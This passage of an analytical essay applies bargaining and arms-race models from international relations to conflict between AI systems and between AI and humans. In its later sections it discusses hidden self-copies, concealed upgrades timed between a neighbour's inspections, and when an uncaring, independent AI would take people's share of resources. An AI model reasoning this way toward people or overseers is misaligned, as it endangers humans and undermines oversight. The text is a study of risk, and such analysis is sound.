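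The threshold of 0.34 assumes that tomorrow B will give A as much as it can credibly promise. If B instead uses its new strength to leave A only what A could get by fighting, peace is worth 1 + 0.9(10q − 1) = 9q + 0.1 to A. A then attacks whenever q is below about 0.54.

| A's chance of winning tomorrow | Value of peace to A if B is as generous as it can credibly be | Value of peace to A if B drives the hardest bargain | What A does today (war is worth 5) |
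|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 7.3 | 5.5 | keeps the peace |
| 0.5 | 6.4 | 4.6 | depends on the terms it expects |
| 0.4 | 5.5 | 3.7 | depends on the terms it expects |
| 0.3 | 4.6 | 2.8 | attacks |

The speed of the shift matters more than its total size. Suppose A's chance of winning a war falls by 0.05 a period for ten periods, from 0.6 to 0.1, and B always offers A the least it will accept. B can still keep the peace by giving A 0.95 of the output in the first period, 0.90 in the second, and so on down to 0.50 in the tenth and nothing after that. In each period, A does as well as it would by fighting. But if A's chance fell by 0.06 in one period, even that period's entire output would not be enough to compensate A, so A would attack.

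Powell derives a general condition from this. Peaceful bargains fail when the rising side's value from fighting tomorrow, discounted to today, exceeds its value from fighting today by more than the two sides save by avoiding war. In the example, they save 2 units. If q is 0.3, B's war value rises from 3 today to 6 tomorrow. The 6 is worth 5.4 after discounting, which is 2.4 more than 3. This gain exceeds the 2 units saved, so there is war.

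As Fearon points out, the declining side in this model fights to avoid the worse peace it would have to accept later, even if it doesn't fear an attack. So between indifferent agents A and B, where A is declining, a credible assurance that B will never attack wouldn't be enough for A. A would also need to know that B won't use its strength to demand more.

B also loses from the war, because it gets 3 from fighting today, while a permanent half share would be worth 5. So B could gain by limiting its own growth or by passing some of its new strength to A. Fearon interprets the old European practice of "compensation" this way. A state that had gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too, which reduced their reason to attack it.

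B could also try to arrange a penalty for breaking its promise. If q is 0.3, A needs a promise worth about 4.4 tomorrow, but B could then push A down to 2. The penalty would have to be at least 2.4 units, almost a quarter of the station's total value. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, find the same difficulty with promises that the United States might make before acquiring very powerful AI. The more it could gain by breaking a promise, the larger the penalty would have to be. Its intentions might also change once it had that power. They therefore consider "foreclosure guarantees", actions that would make it very hard or impossible for the United States to threaten its rivals' survival later.

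Changing intentions could be an even greater problem between AI systems than between governments. A government's aims shift as officials come and go, but a developer can retrain or replace an AI system between one period and the next. Even if B proved to A that it did not aim to expand, A would still have to consider whether B's next version would.

### The advantage of striking first

A first-strike advantage can also prevent a deal. Suppose A wins with probability 0.75 if it strikes first and 0.45 if B does, and each side's costs are still 0.1. A will stay at peace only if its share is at least 0.65. B would win with probability 0.55 by striking first, so it insists on at least 0.45, which leaves A no more than 0.55. No border satisfies both sides. In general, no border works when striking first instead of second raises A's chance of winning by more than a + b.

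Fearon illustrates the advantage of striking first with two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than have a gunfight, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. As in the first section, the prospect of meeting again doesn't keep the peace, because a dead victim can't retaliate. Powell treats this advantage as another shift in power, because an agent that chooses not to strike gives its opponent the chance to strike first.

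Fearon doubts that this advantage has often caused a war by itself. European leaders thought it was large in 1914, yet they had lived peacefully with the same weapons until July. He thinks the advantage more often makes other problems worse by narrowing the range of stable borders. Experiments with language models give a reason for caution about AI, though. In the basic version of a game in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), agents could attack or do nothing, and almost every war began in the first period.

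### Bargaining over the sources of power

Sometimes the thing in dispute is a source of strength. In 1939, Stalin demanded that Finland give up some small islands, which he seems to have thought necessary for defending Leningrad. The Finns refused partly because they expected him to use the islands to press for more, and the Winter War followed. Disputes between AI systems over computing hardware could be similar, since the chips one system hands over would help the other plan an attack.

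This doesn't always lead to war. Powell describes a later result of Fearon's in which one side gives up territory step by step. If each small concession changes the odds of victory only slightly, the sides never fight, although one may lose a great deal. War becomes possible when a small concession causes a jump in strength, as when a border reaches a mountain pass. In one version of the model, where the side giving ground has all the bargaining power and war destroys a fifth of the benefits, the odds of victory have to jump by at least 25 percentage points for war to occur.

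AI systems could transfer chips or processor time in very small amounts, which should make bargains over them easier than bargains over mountain passes. But this depends on how much each transfer changes a system's strength. Even a small batch of chips could make a system much stronger if it let the system break its neighbour's defences for the first time.

### Stakes that cannot be split

Suppose A and B both want the only site on the plain with enough water, and neither can use half of it. No division of the site lies in the bargaining range. Fearon accepts that this could in principle cause war, but he thinks such cases are rare because states can usually offer money, make concessions on another issue, or take turns. Another option is a lottery, which Mafia families have apparently used to share out construction contracts.

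Powell uses a lottery to argue that the real obstacle is commitment. War resembles a lottery in which A gets the site with probability 0.6, except that each side also loses 0.1 by fighting. Drawing lots with the same odds avoids that loss, so it is worth 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B, compared with 0.5 and 0.3 from war. But if B loses the draw, it has nothing, and fighting is still worth 0.3 to it, so it attacks. A expects this, so the lottery is worthless unless something binds the loser to the result.

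The same reasoning applies to agents that like risk. Suppose each side values a share at its square, so that half the plain is worth only a quarter as much as the whole. A would then need at least 71 per cent of the plain to prefer peace, and B at least 55 per cent. No division gives both sides enough, but both would still prefer the lottery to war. AI systems with all-or-nothing goals may likewise have no use for a compromise, but they could still avoid war if they could bind themselves to the result of a lottery.

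### Commitments that clash

The ability to make binding commitments creates a different danger. Suppose both sides know all the figures in the earlier example of the plain, where A's share can lie between 0.5 and 0.7. Before they meet, each can either stay flexible or bind itself to hold out for good terms. If both stay flexible, A gets 0.6. If only A holds out, it gets 0.68, and if only B does, A gets 0.52. If both hold out, they fight, and A gets 0.5.

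Suppose A thinks B will stay flexible with probability r. Holding out is worth 0.68r + 0.5(1 − r) to A, and staying flexible is worth 0.6r + 0.52(1 − r), so holding out is better whenever r is above 20 per cent. B faces the same calculation. If each thinks the other has an even chance of staying flexible, both bind themselves to hold out. They then go to war even though each judged the other's strength correctly and could keep a promise.

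An agent can do better still by showing its rival that it is already committed, because the rival's best reply is then to give way. Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The "Commitment Races" problem* that this could push agents to commit before they have thought carefully about the consequences. In his example, two AGIs each decide early on to punish anyone who bullies them, but adopt slightly different definitions of a fair demand. When they meet years later, each regards the other as a bully, and both are committed to fighting.

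Rational agents might anticipate this and choose safer commitments. Clifton mentions a proposal by Yudkowsky for agents with different standards of fairness, in which an agent accepts an unfair demand only some of the time, so that the other agent gains nothing by making it. If B thinks 0.6 is a fair share for A and A demands 0.7, B can accept slightly less than half the time and otherwise fight. A then expects slightly less than 0.6 from demanding 0.7, so it has no reason to demand that much. But if A sincerely believes that 0.7 is fair and won't ask for less, they still fight about half the time.

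Clifton also suggests commitments with fallbacks. If two agents' first commitments are incompatible, a further commitment would send the dispute to a second bargaining process, and so on. It is unsettled whether such methods would remove the danger. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), reported a potentially fatal flaw in its own argument in April 2025. It still claimed, more modestly, that the proposed method might stop a small overlap between demands from turning into a disaster.

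### Whether AI systems could disclose and commit better than states

States have few ways to prove what they intend, but AI systems may have more because one program can sometimes examine another. Clifton suggests that an AGI could let its rival inspect a copy of it until the rival understood its commitments. The AGI could also build a successor designed to follow a treaty, perhaps by merging the two sides' goals.

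If AI systems could prove facts about themselves, they would disclose some private information even without an agreement to do so. A very strong system would prove its strength to get better terms. The strongest of the systems that stayed silent would then have reason to do the same, since its rival would otherwise assume it was average for that group. This would continue until rivals could infer that any system still silent was weak. This "unravelling" can fail when the evidence of strength also exposes a vulnerability, as revealing Japan's war plan would have done in 1904.

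A system can deal with this case through conditional disclosure, which means revealing its secrets only if its rival commits to accept a particular kind of settlement and not to use the secrets against it. In one arrangement, each side makes a copy of itself, and the copies examine each other and send back only the information needed for a bargain. Japan's copy could have shown its plan to Russia's, and Russia would have learned only that its chance of winning was lower than it had thought. Clifton cites a 2022 paper, written with DiGiovanni, which shows that agents that can disclose conditionally and make commitments always have an efficient equilibrium available.

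That result shows what would be possible with the right tools, but Clifton gives three reasons to doubt that agents will have them when they first need them. First, a system that takes months to make itself transparent could fall behind a rival that uses the time to become stronger. Second, early systems may be able to start a destructive conflict before they can inspect another system or design a trustworthy successor. Third, some facts may always be hard to disclose. If the only way to learn how a complex system would act in a war is to run a simulation that takes a lot of computation, a short proof won't be enough, and a rival may not be able to tell whether it has been given the real system to examine.

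*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) raises a similar practical objection. Commitments that depend on each other require agents to reveal their strategies or source code, which may be impractical, and two agents may implement their commitments in incompatible ways. Current models can at least reason about the need to make promises credible, but this doesn't give them a way to bind themselves. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Claude reasoned explicitly about credibility in 85 per cent of the simulated nuclear crises it played.

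Partial progress could also make things worse. Clifton warns that agents whose threats became somewhat more credible might make and carry out more of them. Better commitment also does not prevent conflicting commitments, because agents may still have to bind themselves before they know what others have done. For neutral neighbours, the most useful ability is probably inspection. A could check that B's next upgrade will not enable an attack, even if the two agree on nothing else.

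### From war with humanity to war between AI systems

*Will AI and humanity go to war?* (Goldstein, 2025) applies the bargaining model to people and AGIs of roughly human-level power, and argues that three causes of war would be especially likely between them: information failures, shifts in power, and a lack of "focal points" (obvious stopping places that each side expects the other to respect). These causes apply to two AI systems to different degrees.

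Some information problems would be much the same between two AI systems as between AI systems and people. Goldstein notes that test scores don't translate into a chance of military victory, that nobody can reliably read an AI system's plans from its internal workings, and that neither side would have earlier wars to learn from. When facing AI systems, people might also underestimate them because they think of them as obedient tools, or misjudge how weapons designed for use against human bodies would affect machines. Two AI systems should be less prone to these errors. They may also analyse evidence in similar ways, especially if they come from the same developer, and so reach closer estimates of who would win.

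The objection about focal points applies least well to peace between AI systems, because Goldstein is mainly concerned with keeping a war limited. In the paper's illustration, each side gets 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total one. A side that escalates alone gets 0.3, and its opponent gets nothing. Restraint is worthwhile only if a side thinks its opponent is at least 50 per cent likely to show restraint too. Human armies have managed to show restraint partly because they can retaliate in kind, and each has cities and civilians that it wants the other to spare. An AI system may have nothing comparable to offer people in return.

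Two AI systems are more alike, and both may depend on data centres and power lines, so each can avoid attacking the other's and expect the same treatment. Neutral neighbours also need a focal point before any war, because the bargaining range contains many possible borders and they may never discuss which to use. A river across the plain would work, and so would a record of who built what. There may be no equally obvious way to divide control of shared networks or software, and the two systems would have no history of respecting such a division.

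The argument from power shifts carries over most fully to conflict between AI systems. Goldstein expects AI systems to grow stronger as developers use more computing power and data, sometimes in sudden jumps, and perhaps faster once AI improves AI, so people would see the balance of power move against them. Two AI systems that improve at the same rate avoid this problem, but developers release upgrades at different times, and one system may find an improvement that the other lacks. Each upgrade or improvement could cause the kind of rapid shift that makes an attack worthwhile in Powell's model, and a system might face such a shift whenever the other was due for an upgrade.

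A compromise over self-improvement would be difficult for the same reason, since an agent allowed to improve even a little would become a little stronger. An agent that expects to fall behind could also put more resources into its defences. The basic bargaining model leaves this out because it includes the losses from fighting but assumes that arming takes no resources.

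## Armed peace without agreement

An armed peace is an equilibrium in which two agents both spend on defence and neither attacks. It is the closest state in the formal literature to neutral coexistence, because the agents neither fight nor make a deal. Without an agreement, each agent has to decide how much output to give up for protection, and its best choice depends on what the other does. For the cable-maker, guards, walls and spare machines use steel and power that could have gone into cable.

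### What fighting effort buys

Hirshleifer (1995), in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, defines anarchy as a system in which participants can seize and defend resources with nobody above them to regulate it. Hirshleifer's examples include gangs in Prohibition-era Chicago, claim jumpers in the California gold rush and animals that hold territories. Each participant divides its effort between using what it holds and fighting to keep or enlarge it. If two agents put F₁ and F₂ into fighting, the first agent's share of what they contest is

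F₁ᵐ / (F₁ᵐ + F₂ᵐ).

The exponent m, called the decisiveness of fighting, measures how strongly an advantage in fighting effort raises an agent's share. An agent that puts in twice its rival's fighting effort gets a share of about 59 per cent at m = 0.5, 67 per cent at m = 1 and 89 per cent at m = 3. When m is low, an agent soon gains less from extra fighting than from extra production.

Hirshleifer found that anarchy lasts only if decisiveness is low enough and incomes stay above a viability minimum, the least a participant needs to survive. Otherwise it dissolves, either into a formless struggle that he calls "amorphy" or into something more organised, such as a hierarchy.

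Decisiveness matters so much because the agents fight over the same resources they need for fighting. Suppose the cable-maker and the tile-maker start with half the plain each, and the cable-maker devotes twice as large a fraction of its holding to fighting. At m = 0.5, the cable-maker first gains about 1.4 times as much land as the tile-maker. It can then use the extra land to fight for more, and its share grows until it holds twice as much. At m = 0.75, its share grows until it holds eight times as much. At m = 1 or above, the division never settles, and the lead grows until one agent has everything.

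Two equally placed agents that foresee this will each spend a fraction m/(2 − m) of their holdings on fighting. That is a third at m = 0.5 and 60 per cent at m = 0.75, and it approaches 100 per cent as m approaches 1. The arrangement can therefore end before m reaches 1, because the agents have too little left to meet the viability minimum. If each agent needs 15 per cent of the plain's total output to maintain its machinery, both fall short once m passes about 0.82.

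*Anarchy* (Skaperdas 2005) reviews models in which two countries contest what they have produced ("butter") but not the resources they used to produce it. Higher decisiveness still means more arms and less production, but the spiral doesn't start. Two equal countries each spend a fraction m/(1 + m) of their resources on arms, where m is the decisiveness of conflict.

| Decisiveness m | Share won by twice the effort | Spent on arms when only the product is at stake | Spent on arms when the resource base is at stake |
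|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59% | 33% | 33% |
| 0.75 | 63% | 43% | 60% |
| 1 | 67% | 50% | no lasting division |
| 3 | 89% | 75% | no lasting division |

An AI system that diverts some of its neighbour's electricity for a month resembles the case in the third column, while one that captures its neighbour's chips and uses them to capture more resembles the case in the fourth.

A more productive agent can end up with less power than its rival. Suppose A and B both generate electricity and contest the total, and A generates four times as much as B for the same effort. At m = 1, A makes half as many arms as B and ends up with a third of the electricity, because each unit of effort A spends on arms means giving up four times as much output. Skaperdas finds a strong tendency for productivity gains to reduce power, though he warns that this isn't a law, since other production functions and aversion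 to risk can change the result. He cites work by Gonzalez in which a country would turn down a better technique even if it were free. An agent with no wish to attack may also have to commit heavily to conflict. Chowdhury and Topolyan (2025), in *The attack-and-defense conflict with the gun-and-butter dilemma*, model one attacker and one defender and find that the defender may spend more on the conflict than the attacker does.

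Hausken (2006), in *The Stability of Anarchy and Breakdown of Production*, gets the opposite of Hirshleifer's result when the contestants are groups. Each member would rather leave the fighting to the others, because fighting uses its own resources while the whole group shares the gains. This collective action problem allows fighting and production to coexist even when decisiveness, m, is above 1 and every member has a strict income requirement. The equilibrium is easier to disrupt when decisiveness or the cost of fighting rises, or when the groups are equal in size or differ in how efficiently they fight.

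Whether this can sustain anarchy among AI systems depends on what counts as one agent. A thousand copies of the cable-maker that all want the same cable have no reason to leave the fighting to each other, so they are more like Hirshleifer's single contestant. A loose alliance of systems with separate goals would be more like one of Hausken's groups.

Anarchy in these models can also last without peace. Fearon (2011), in *Arming and Arms Races*, points out that nobody in such models decides whether to attack. The modeller either assumes a war or lets resources change hands automatically according to the balance of arms. Chicago's gangs could meet both of Hirshleifer's conditions and still fight each other every week.

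### Peace when attacking is a choice

Powell's *Guns, Butter, and Anarchy* (1993) models two states that repeatedly decide, with no final round, how to divide their resources between arms and the things they value for their own sake, and whether to attack. Powell established sufficient conditions for an equilibrium in which neither ever attacks. Among the peaceful equilibria, one pair of payoffs is better for both states than any other. He also concluded that anarchy, as the model represents it, has little to do with international politics in particular, which makes the analysis easier to apply to other agents that cannot hold each other to agreements.

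Such a peace can hold only if each side is armed well enough that the other would do no better by attacking than by staying at peace, even after preparing as well as it can. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, by Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, calls this condition the "war constraint" in a later model.

Let two AI systems each receive 1 unit of resources per period and spend a fraction a of it on arms. With a discount factor δ of 0.9, permanent peace is worth

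(1 − a) / (1 − 0.9) = 10(1 − a).

An attacker's best plan is to spend one whole period's income on arms. Let it need three times the defender's arms for an even chance, so that it wins with probability 1/(1 + 3a). From the next period on, the winner has its own income plus 30 per cent of the loser's, and no further need of arms. The loser gets nothing. Attacking is then worth

9 × 1.3 / (1 + 3a) = 11.7 / (1 + 3a).

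At a = 0.1, attacking and keeping the peace are both worth 9, so 10 per cent is the least that each system can spend on arms and still deter the other. Below that, attacking is worth more than peace. Attacking is also worth more above about 57 per cent, because keeping the peace then uses so much of each system's resources.

| Change to the example | Least spending on arms that keeps the peace |
|---|---|
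| None | 10% |
| Attacker needs 2.25 times the defender's arms for an even chance | 24% |
| Attacker needs only twice the defender's arms | no level is enough |
| Winner keeps 40% of the loser's income | 18% |
| δ is 0.95 | 15% |

The last row differs from the repeated game, where patience helped to keep the peace because the victim survived to fight back. Here, the attacker gives up one period's output and, if it wins, never has to arm again. A patient agent therefore finds the gamble more attractive, and its neighbour has to arm more heavily to deter it.

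An armed peace wastes resources in every period, and a decisive war ends the waste. This is also a reason for war that the bargaining range alone leaves out. Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2018), in *Problems of Commitment in Arming and War*, trace the waste to the lack of binding contracts. If two agents cannot commit to limiting arms, both must keep arming even when they settle, since arms determine who gets the larger share. Bressler and colleagues give the example of Toyotomi Hideyoshi, who had unified Japan by 1590 and was left with a huge, expensive and idle army, which he sent into Korea two years later.

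### Who can respond before it is too late

The peace in Powell's model depends on the order of moves. His two states take turns, so if A cuts its arms, B can respond before A can restore them. In *Strategic Militarization, Deterrence and Wars* (Jackson and Morelli, 2007), both countries choose their arms at the same time, see each other's choices and then decide whether to fight. If the costs of war are moderate, a permanent armed peace almost never holds in this model.

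Suppose countries A and B both spend 10 per cent on arms and both clearly prefer peace to an attack. A could cut its spending to 9.9 per cent. B has already chosen its arms for the period and still prefers peace, so A saves the difference at no risk. B can do the same. Arms levels fall until one country does better by arming heavily and attacking. The only exception requires both sides to be exactly indifferent between war and peace, and even the slightest change in the cost of war would end that indifference.

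In one example, each country values the next period half as much as the present one, and the winner of a war gains half of the loser's future income. If war costs each side more than half of one period's income, neither side arms or attacks. If it costs less than an eighth, both can spend 37.5 per cent of their income on arms and fight immediately, because the winner will not need to arm again. Between those values, war is possible but not certain in each period. Such a peace may last a long time, but even a 1 per cent risk per period makes war more likely than not within 69 periods.

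In the middle range, countries must vary their arms unpredictably. Jackson and Morelli prove that every symmetric equilibrium includes three types of arms levels. "Doves" arm lightly, never attack and are sometimes attacked. "Hawks" arm heavily, attack doves and are never attacked. "Deterrents" arm just enough to deter hawks from attacking, though a lower level would serve them better against a weakly armed neighbour.

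The deterrents are necessary because hawks and doves alone can't form a stable mix. Hawks fight doves but not other hawks. A dove that becomes a hawk therefore gains at least as much against a hawk as against a dove, and it also avoids the damage of a war. If the change is worthwhile against doves, it is even more worthwhile against hawks, so every dove would make it. Deterrents make being a hawk less rewarding, because a hawk that meets one has spent resources on arms it can't profitably use.

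More decisive weapons make war less frequent in this model. When a hawk becomes more likely to beat a dove, countries shift towards the deterrent level and more encounters end peacefully, though total spending on arms may rise. This seems to contradict Hirshleifer, but the results differ because his contestants, unlike these countries, cannot choose not to fight, and their shares always follow their effort.

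Jackson and Morelli compared one part of the theory with data on wars from 1816 to 2000. In their model, wars should become rarer, disputes more common and arms levels more varied as settlements become easier to reach. All three trends appear in the data, but the decline in wars is statistically weak, and explicit negotiated settlements became less common over the period. The number of countries and the technology of war also changed greatly, so the match gives the model only slight support.

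For two neighbours, the choice between these models depends on whether each can see a change in the other's arms and respond in time. Secrecy makes the problem worse. Jackson and Morelli describe a model by Meirowitz and Sartori in which neither side can observe the other's arms. If some level of arms guaranteed peace in that model, each side would secretly spend less on arms, and the guarantee would fail.

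One possible remedy is to give arms a use besides deterrence. Bressler and colleagues follow Fearon in assuming that states also bargain over other issues and that better-armed states get better terms. A state that reduces its arms then immediately gets worse terms, even if nobody attacks it. Neutral neighbours have less to bargain over, so this incentive to stay armed may be missing unless the border between them moves with the balance of arms.

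### Arms that last

The models of Powell and of Jackson and Morelli also assume that each side must buy its arms again every period, as a state pays its soldiers each year. In Fearon's model, arms accumulate. Each state can build one unit per period, and an attack succeeds if the attacker has at least k times as many units as the defender. In equilibrium, two identical states build until neither could win by adding one unit while the other added none. Each stops at the smallest whole number of units greater than 1/(k − 1).

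If k = 3, the states stop at one unit each, because a two-to-one advantage isn't enough. If k = 1.5 they stop at three, and if k = 1.1 they stop at eleven. The stopping point rises without limit as k approaches 1. Once the states stop, they remain at peace and spend nothing more on arms, so the total cost of deterrence is limited. However, the model leaves out upkeep. In practice, states would have to spend every year to replace weapons that wear out or become obsolete.

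In a version of the model where larger forces improve the odds of winning but don't guarantee it, states build up more arms before stopping when they want each other's territory more, war costs less, offence has a greater advantage, and each takes longer to notice that the other has started building. If reaching that level of arms would cost too much, they fight at the outset.

Fearon also partly analyses a case in which a "security seeker", which has no use for new territory, faces a "greedy" state that wants it. A satiable agent beside one that always wants more would be in much the same position. In Fearon's case, both sides randomise between building arms and holding back. The security seeker arms more on average, since the greedy state wants a large force only if it can use it. The race can end in an attack if the greedy state builds and the other doesn't, although Fearon's results suggest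 this is fairly unlikely.

### The offence-defence balance

The offence-defence balance covers technology, geography, tactics and everything else that helps or hinders an attacker, except the quantity of arms. It differs from decisiveness, which is how much a side gains from a larger effort. The balance concerns how much an attacker gains by moving first against a defender with equal forces. Bressler and colleagues show that two states with equal arms can be in any of four situations.

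| | Attacking a peaceful neighbour pays | Attacking a peaceful neighbour doesn't pay |
|---|---|---|
| **Offence has the advantage** | Both attack | Peace and mutual attack are both equilibria |
| **Defence has the advantage** | One attacks and the other defends | Peace is the only equilibrium |

Neutral coexistence is secure only in the bottom right cell. In the top right, two agents that both prefer peace may still fight, because each does better by attacking if it expects the other to attack. This is a version of the security dilemma, in which one side's precautions threaten the other.

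Bressler and colleagues argue that agents' welfare follows a U shape as offence gets stronger. It is high when defence is dominant, lowest in the middle and higher again when offence is dominant. As offence improves from a low level, peace requires more and more arms, as in the numerical example above. Eventually the states cannot afford enough arms to keep the peace, and they go to war. If offence improves further, war becomes cheaper for two reasons. Extra arms matter less when most of the advantage comes from being the attacker, so each side spends less on them. The war is also shorter. In the model, a military operation ends in stalemate with probability 1/(s + 1), where s is the ratio of defending to attacking forces that gives an even fight. The expected number of operations is 11 when s is one tenth, 2 when s is 1, and 1.1 when s is 10.

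Average welfare recovers on the right-hand side of the U because one state eliminates the other and no longer needs arms, so the recovery doesn't help neutral coexistence. The paper's main examples, the unifications of Japan and of ancient China, ended with a single ruler. For two AI systems, this half of the curve represents conditions in which each would rather take a fair gamble on being destroyed than spend another century guarding its border. Bressler and colleagues rank strong defence first and warn that leaders have often started wars in the mistaken belief that attack would be quick and decisive.

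None of this applies under what Bressler and colleagues call the "Pyrrhic victory condition", in which a state would prefer peace even to an attack that was certain to succeed. Neither side then attacks, however strong offence is, and neither has to arm. In the numerical example, a certain victory would be worth about 1 + 11.7 = 12.7 to the attacker, compared with 10 from an unarmed peace, so the condition holds only if war would cost the attacker more than 2.7 periods' income. Nuclear weapons may create this condition between states that can each retaliate after a first strike. Bressler and colleagues suggest that it would then still protect them if cyberweapons or AI-enabled weapons favoured attackers.

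An unarmed peace would be the purest form of neutral coexistence, since neither agent would give up any output on account of the other. Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2021) study a peace that only preserves the status quo in a single-period model of guns and butter, and ask what helps or hinders an outcome in which nobody arms.

### More than two agents

With three or more agents, a balance between any two is not enough to keep the peace, because others can combine against one of them. Niou and Ordeshook, in *Stability in Anarchic International Systems*, model states with no outside authority to enforce agreements. Each state wants as much as possible of one divisible resource, which also determines who wins a conflict. They ask when a balance of power or collective security would guarantee every state's sovereignty.

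*Balance of Power and System Stability* distinguishes two kinds of stability. A system has "system stability" if every state can guarantee its own continued existence. Neutral coexistence requires the stronger kind, "resource stability", in which every state can also keep the resources it currently holds.

A side can survive and still lose resources. Suppose that A, B and C hold 40, 35 and 25 units, and that any side with more than half the total can defeat the rest. A and B could combine to divide C's holdings, but C can save itself by giving 10 units to A, which leaves 50, 35 and 15. A now holds exactly half. If A took any more, it could go on to defeat B, so B has a strong reason to defend C rather than join an attack on it. All three survive, but C has lost two fifths of its holdings without any fighting. The new division is also safer than the old one, because B and C together can block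 A and no other pair has a reason to combine. If A had started with 55 units, B and C could not have stopped it from defeating them.

B's support for C is a form of cooperation, even though B is indifferent to C and acts only to save itself. Agents that refused all joint action would be easier to defeat one at a time. So neutral coexistence among many systems may depend on whether they are ready to abandon neutrality when one of them threatens to dominate the others. The decisiveness of fighting also limits how many systems can coexist. In Hausken's model, the number of groups that can last in equilibrium falls as fighting becomes more decisive and rises as it requires more resources.

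### What would set these parameters for AI systems

These models were designed for states, animals and people, and they don't include estimates of decisiveness or the offence-defence balance for AI systems. Any values for those parameters are therefore conjecture, although the models can be used to identify which facts would matter.

**Cyber offence** could make fighting highly decisive. An attacker that finds one serious flaw may gain control of every machine that shares it, while one that narrowly misses it may get nothing. Captured computers are also useful at once, unlike a bombed factory, so the winner might keep much more than the 30 per cent in the numerical example. Because those computers could support the next attack, the contest would be over the resource base, where Hirshleifer's spiral can begin. However, a defender can repair flaws it has seen and disconnect its most important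 machines. Two systems built on different software would also share fewer flaws than two built on the same code.

Copying probably favours defence when the stake is survival. A system with hidden copies of itself can retaliate after losing its main site, which restores the threat that kept the peace in the repeated game and makes a Pyrrhic victory more likely. But copying may also let a system turn production into arms very quickly. The same processors that schedule the tile-maker's kilns could search for weaknesses in the cable-maker's network an hour later, with no change visible from outside. Such arms are hard to count, and a neighbour may not be able to respond before they take effect. These conditions are closer to Jackson and Morelli's than to Powell's.

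**Dispersal** makes it harder to destroy everything in one attack, so an attacker would need more effort for the same chance of victory. It protects survival better than holdings. Copies on a few distant servers would preserve the tile-maker's goal but could not fire any tiles without kilns and power. In Niou and Ordeshook's terms, dispersal might produce system stability without resource stability. Defending many sites may also take more resources than defending one.

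**Speed** matters mainly relative to detection. In Fearon's model with k = 1.5, two states stop arming at three units each if either could add one unit before the other noticed, and at eleven each if either could add five. Faster AI systems could build more in a day, but they could also check on each other every second, and if both abilities improved equally, the stopping point wouldn't move. Monitoring may not keep up, because a system can hide a software change more easily than an army can hide tanks. The risk would be greatest if one system could complete an upgrade and an attack between two of its neighbour's inspections.

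## Unequal power and the role of law

If one system completes such an upgrade and its neighbour never catches up, the weaker system can no longer win a war or come close to winning one. It then keeps its share only if the stronger system still has a reason to leave it alone. Most detailed work on this question is about humans as the weaker party and AI as the stronger. Much of it also applies to two AI systems, with some important changes.

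### Two benchmarks for the weaker party

In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) examines the hope that people and AI will keep needing each other and therefore stay on good terms. In biology, mutualism is a relationship that benefits both partners. To judge whether a relationship benefits someone, we need to know what they would have had without it. Mohseni calls this the no-interaction baseline, which is each party's situation if the other did not exist. The disagreement point is each party's situation if the two fail to reach an agreement.

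An AI system can end up with far less when bargaining fails than it would have had if it had never met the other system. Suppose a tile-making AI, alone on a plain, would fire 100 loads of tiles a day. A cable-making AI arrives, and if they fail to agree, it will take the best clay pits and leave the tile-maker with 60 loads. The tile-maker will then accept any deal worth more than 60, because that is all bargaining guarantees it. If they settle on 70, they are at peace and neither wants to go back to fighting, but the tile-maker would have been better off if they had never met.

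### What a much stronger party would leave

In Mohseni's model, people and an AI divide one unit of resources. People get a share x and the AI gets the rest, which it turns into progress on its own goal at a rate of κ per unit. The AI's independence, θ, is the fraction of its productivity that it would keep without human help, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

Let h be the share of resources people need to be as well off as they were before AI. h can be small, because AI also makes the resources people hold more productive. With the payoff function Mohseni uses for calculations, a twentyfold rise in productivity lowers h to 5 per cent.

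An AI that doesn't care about people gives them resources only as payment. With their help it produces κ(1 − x), and without it κθ, so it prefers their help when

x < 1 − θ.

The AI would give up at most 10 per cent of all resources at θ = 0.9, which covers the 5 per cent that people need, but at most 3 per cent at θ = 0.97, which is too little. The transfer must also be large enough to keep human labour and infrastructure running. Capability does not affect this condition because κ multiplies both sides.

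People can also protect themselves by being able to do damage. Let γ be the output the AI would lose if bargaining failed, as a fraction of what it could produce with all the resources and full productivity. The AI then prefers leaving a share x to fighting only if x < 1 − θ + γ. For a fully independent AI, θ is 1, and people can keep the share they need only if

h < γ.

This is an extreme case of the bargaining range described earlier. If A is certain to win a war but would lose *a* by fighting it, A accepts no less than 1 − *a*, so B can keep at most *a*.

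As the AI grows, the same damage matters less to it. Suppose people could destroy 10 units of its output. When the AI can produce 100 units, that is 10 per cent, so it would lose less by giving up 5 per cent of its resources than by fighting. When it can produce 1,000 units, the same damage is 1 per cent, and it would lose five times as much by leaving people their 5 per cent as by fighting.

| Output the AI could produce with everything | Loss from conflict | Share people need | Output given up by leaving that share | What an uncaring, independent AI prefers |
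|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 (10%) | 5% | 5 | leaving it |
| 200 | 10 (5%) | 5% | 10 | neither |
| 1,000 | 10 (1%) | 5% | 50 | taking it |
| 1,000 | 10 (1%) | 0.5% | 5 | leaving it |
| 1,000 | 100 (10%) | 5% | 50 | leaving it |

The last two rows show how people could stay safe despite the AI's growth. In the fourth, supporting people takes fewer resources, because the resources they hold are 200 times as productive as before AI. Mohseni doubts that this could continue indefinitely, since people need land, food and energy, and technology reduces those needs only up to a point. In the fifth, the damage people can do grows with the AI. For example, cutting a power line that feeds a tenth of its factories reduces its output by a tenth, however large that output is. Mohseni assumes that γ falls as capability rises but doesn't derive this from the model, and the assumption fails if the AI's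 weak points grow along with it.

If h < γ, an acceptable deal exists, but an AI with enough bargaining power would offer people no more than their disagreement point. In the first row, if people would lose 30 per cent of their former payoff when bargaining failed, they would accept about 2.9 per cent of the resources instead of the 5 per cent they need.

The AI might also leave people their share because it cares about them. If they can't threaten it and it doesn't depend on them, the weight it gives to their payoff would have to exceed what it gives up divided by what they gain. In Mohseni's units, that means a weight of about 8 when the AI can produce 100 units and about 79 when it can produce 1,000. The figures depend on how one measures the payoffs, but the tenfold increase doesn't. The same goodwill that protects a weaker party today may therefore fail to protect it after the AI is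 upgraded. If the AI's goal can be fully satisfied, the required weight need not keep rising.

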